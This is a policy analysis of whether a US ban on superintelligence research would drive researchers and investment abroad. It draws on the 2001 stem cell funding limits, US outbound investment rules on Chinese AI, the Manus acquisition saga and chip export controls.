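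Researchers have studied the United States more carefully. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on stem cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use newer lines with private or state money. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher in California, had announced that summer that he was moving to Cambridge, England, and his departure became the standard example of a brain drain.

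The wider evidence for a brain drain is thin. Levine reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2006 that American stem cell scientists were receiving more job offers from abroad than other biologists, but receiving an offer doesn't mean that a scientist moved.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern used citations to measure how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere built on early stem cell papers, and compared this with other biological research. American work on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected without the policy. Most of the gap appeared between 2001 and 2003, then narrowed. Scientists at elite American universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery.

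This is the strongest study of its kind because it compares the restricted field with others that faced no new limit. It does not show how many people emigrated, since an American who stayed at home and worked with a lab in Britain would also have contributed to the recovery. Bush restricted only federal funding, so American scientists could turn to donations or to state funds such as the $3 billion that California's voters approved in 2004. A superintelligence ban would outlaw the work itself, however it was funded, so the initial fall should be larger and the recovery slower, provided that the government could enforce the ban.

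### American money in Chinese AI

Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups, recorded 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, before the outbound investment rule. Americans took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals accounted for 37 percent of the money the companies raised, but that figure includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so the American share was smaller by an unknown amount.

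*A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), a later report by the Washington think tank CNAS, covers the years up to 2023 and gives very different numbers of deals.

| | Crunchbase data, 2015–2021 | CNAS, 2015–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American investors | 167 | 243 |
| Deals | 401 | 760 |
| Chinese AI companies | 251 | 474 |
| Value | $40.2 billion, including non-American money | $40.29 billion |

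The number of deals nearly doubles between the two counts, while the value hardly changes. Two more years of investment could not plausibly produce that result, so the counts must be based on different methods or definitions. CNAS also attributes the whole sum to American investors. The figures give a rough idea of scale before the rule, but the difference between them does not show a trend.

Chinese investors were the main source of money even then. Of the deals with no American participant, Chinese investors acting alone made 92 percent and supplied at least 71 percent of the value. Americans invested mostly at an early stage, with 91 percent of their deals in venture capital rounds, so a rule that drove them out would mainly affect start-ups.

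No comparable public count exists for the period after the rule took effect in January 2025. Treasury's tally of notifications is not a substitute, because it leaves out deals that investors dropped. In a late 2025 letter, members of the Senate Banking Committee complained that a review of the programme was more than six months late and that Treasury had sent Congress no reports.

Even with good data, one could easily overestimate the rule's effect, because American venture investment in China had already fallen from about $14 billion in 2018 to less than $2 billion in 2022, by Rhodium Group's estimate. China's economy had slowed, Beijing had cracked down on its technology companies, and Chinese start-ups found it harder to sell shares in New York. American investors had also come under political pressure. Sequoia Capital cut ties with its Chinese arm, now called HSG, after years of criticism,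 according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

The separate effect of the rule on American investment remains unknown. No published study seems to have compared Chinese AI companies that the rule covered with similar ones that it left alone, such as those whose models fell below the notification threshold, before and after January 2025. If investment fell much more in the first group, the rule would be the likely cause.

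### How Manus left China and came back

The Manus case shows in detail how a company responded when an American investor came under scrutiny. Manus makes an AI agent, software that does tasks such as research and building websites with little human help. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 developed the early version. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese lawyer's account of the case, dates the creation of a related Singapore company, Butterfly Effect, to around 2023.

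The product became famous within days of its release in March 2025. That spring, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the outbound investment rule covered the deal.

Benchmark's lawyers had advised that it did not, for two reasons. They considered Manus a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba. They also thought it was not a Chinese company, because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in four countries, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China.

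Both arguments had weaknesses. Manus fine-tuned some of the models it used, which can count as development under the rule. Much of its team was still in China, which could have made China its main place of business. No penalty has become public, so it is unclear whether Treasury accepted the lawyers' reading.

Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer, "almost immediately after" Treasury raised its questions, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, says investors feared American scrutiny and the founders also hoped to sell the company for billions of dollars. In a statement reported in TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025), the company said only that it had adjusted some teams to become more efficient.

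Most of Manus's Chinese staff did not move to Singapore. UTS says that 40 of about 120 employees moved and the rest lost their jobs, though Chambers cites press reports that most of the staff relocated. By December, Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said no Chinese ownership would remain. If the deal had survived, Manus would have become an American company's foreign subsidiary, like the London lab in the earlier examples.

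China's commerce ministry said ten days later that it would examine the purchase. Two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China during the inquiry. On 27 April 2026, China's main planning agency prohibited the "foreign acquisition" of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its statement was one line long, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026). Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported Chinese ban on a foreign purchase of an AI company.

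China's claim to authority was bold, since an American company was buying a Singaporean one. Chambers reconstructs the legal argument in three steps:

1. Manus's research began in China, with a Chinese team and a Chinese company.
2. The agency's order referred to the Manus "project", which lets officials treat the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter.
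3. Chinese law lets officials review foreign investment that is "indirect", so they could treat the purchase of the Singapore company as an investment in the original Chinese project.

The agency published no reasons, so this is an inference. RSIS (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly argues that Beijing sees a company's value in its Chinese talent, research and know-how, wherever it is headquartered.

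Congress could do the same in a superintelligence ban by covering any project that began in the United States, even if its owners later moved to Ireland. But China could enforce its order because two founders were within its reach and Meta earned billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers. The US government would have less power over a founder who had already settled in London and had no American assets.

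Meta did not fight the order. It cut Manus off from its internal systems in early June, The Business Times reported in *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). HSG, Tencent and ZhenFund, all early investors in Manus, joined a buyback at about $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest outside investor, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *新股消息* (2026).

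Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the Meta period. By early September it had resumed operations under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). On 8 October its parent company said it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and its existing Chinese backers. A person familiar with the company said it would not start the Hong Kong listing process before 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

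American scrutiny may have pushed Manus out of China, but Beijing's order returned it to Chinese investors. Within months they replaced the American money, supplying several times as much as Benchmark's round had. The money was easy to replace because Manus's annual revenue had reached about $500 million by June. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) noted that Meta's advertising system had contributed to that growth. A new lab with no product would have had more trouble finding investors.

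Manus may still have lost its lead because of the upheaval. 宋 (2026) argues in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* that while the company was changing hands, the large model developers built agents into their own products and open-source tools made agents easier to copy. By then, American and Chinese officials had both intervened, so the investment rule alone can't account for the delay.

After the order, three other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai, were considering dismantling their overseas holding companies, according to a report that Semafor cited. Chinese start-ups often use such holding companies to raise money from foreign investors, so Beijing's response could reduce American investment in Chinese AI more than Treasury's rule did.

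### How much foreign labs need Americans

There seems to be no public count of the US citizens who work at frontier AI labs abroad. Companies' published headcounts for London do not give nationalities. The best-known figures on AI talent come from the think tank MacroPolo, which sorts leading researchers by where they earned their first degree. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that in 2022, 47 percent of them had studied as undergraduates in China. Some of those people have since become American citizens or permanent residents, but the figure does not show how many.

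A ban based on nationality would probably miss much of the world's AI talent. Many researchers now working in the United States are foreign citizens who could go home without breaking a rule for US citizens, and permanent residents could do the same after giving up their green cards. If American labs had to stop frontier research, those researchers would also have a strong reason to leave. A ban might therefore send more expertise abroad than it kept out of foreign labs, at least until other countries passed their own bans.

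Evidence on money is also patchy. Nobody has published what share of foreign frontier training American capital pays for. American firms led the seed round of Ineffable Intelligence, a European lab that aims to build superintelligence, so it relied heavily on American investors at the start. Manus's latest round had no American firm among its named investors, but Manus mostly builds on other companies' models, and a frontier lab needs far more money.

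### Scarce help or faster substitutes

Supporters of controls argue that American skills, equipment and money are hard to replace. Critics reply that cutting off access to them makes other countries develop their own. Bill Gurley, a Benchmark partner, wrote in 2025 that limits on Nvidia's chip sales "will enhance & accelerate Chinese AI innovation". Benchmark was investing in Manus at the time, so he had an interest in the outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

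An academic study of 30 semiconductor companies found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the study and adds that Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power through the cloud and sped up their own research. But a moderate effect could be hard to detect in such a small sample. China was also subsidising its chip industry heavily, so the companies might have innovated even faster without the controls.

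DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models surprised American investors in early 2025, is the usual example of successful adaptation. It became more efficient under pressure, but *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that it trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip the American company had designed to comply with the earlier US limits. The example supports the critics' claim that engineers can work around a partial control, but it is weaker evidence that they could manage without American technology altogether.

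The clearest measurements concern American companies. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that affected US suppliers ended relationships with Chinese customers and did not replace them with new ones. The suppliers' revenue, profits, bank credit and employment all fell after the October 2022 controls. American companies clearly obeyed the controls, and their business suffered as a result. The data on suppliers don't show whether their former customers did worse.

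The October 2022 rules restricted people, chips and equipment together, so none of this evidence isolates the effect of losing American staff. A Chinese factory that fell behind might have lacked an American engineer, a machine or both.

Controls can also make their own effects harder to measure. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the American controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, especially if they were using smuggled chips. Its database of these machines covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's estimated AI computing power. A lab that took in American engineers despite a ban would have even more reason to hide them, so the ban might look more successful in its first years than it was.

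### Fewer places to go

Under the chip rule, an American who left a Chinese company could find similar work in California, Japan or the Netherlands. Investors who stopped investing in Shanghai could invest in London labs instead. Both could obey without leaving their field, which probably made the rule easier to follow. A US ban that applied worldwide would remove those options for work on superintelligence. Most engineers could still build ordinary AI, but those determined to keep working on superintelligence would have a stronger reason to renounce their citizenship or hide their work.

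If only the United States had a ban, foreign companies could still find staff and money elsewhere. The London lab could hire British, French and Chinese researchers and raise money in the Gulf. It would probably lose some experienced people and some time, much as American stem cell research lost time after 2001. A government that wanted the lab to succeed could replace much of the lost money and, more slowly, the lost expertise.

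Bans in other countries would do much more than stricter American penalties to keep people, companies and money from moving abroad. If Britain, the Gulf states and China all banned the work too, an engineer who gave up a US passport would gain very little, and a foreign fund that took the place of American investors would be breaking its own country's law. American stem cell scientists recovered from US limits partly by working with partners in countries that had no such limits. Under a shared ban on superintelligence, foreign partners would have to stop too.
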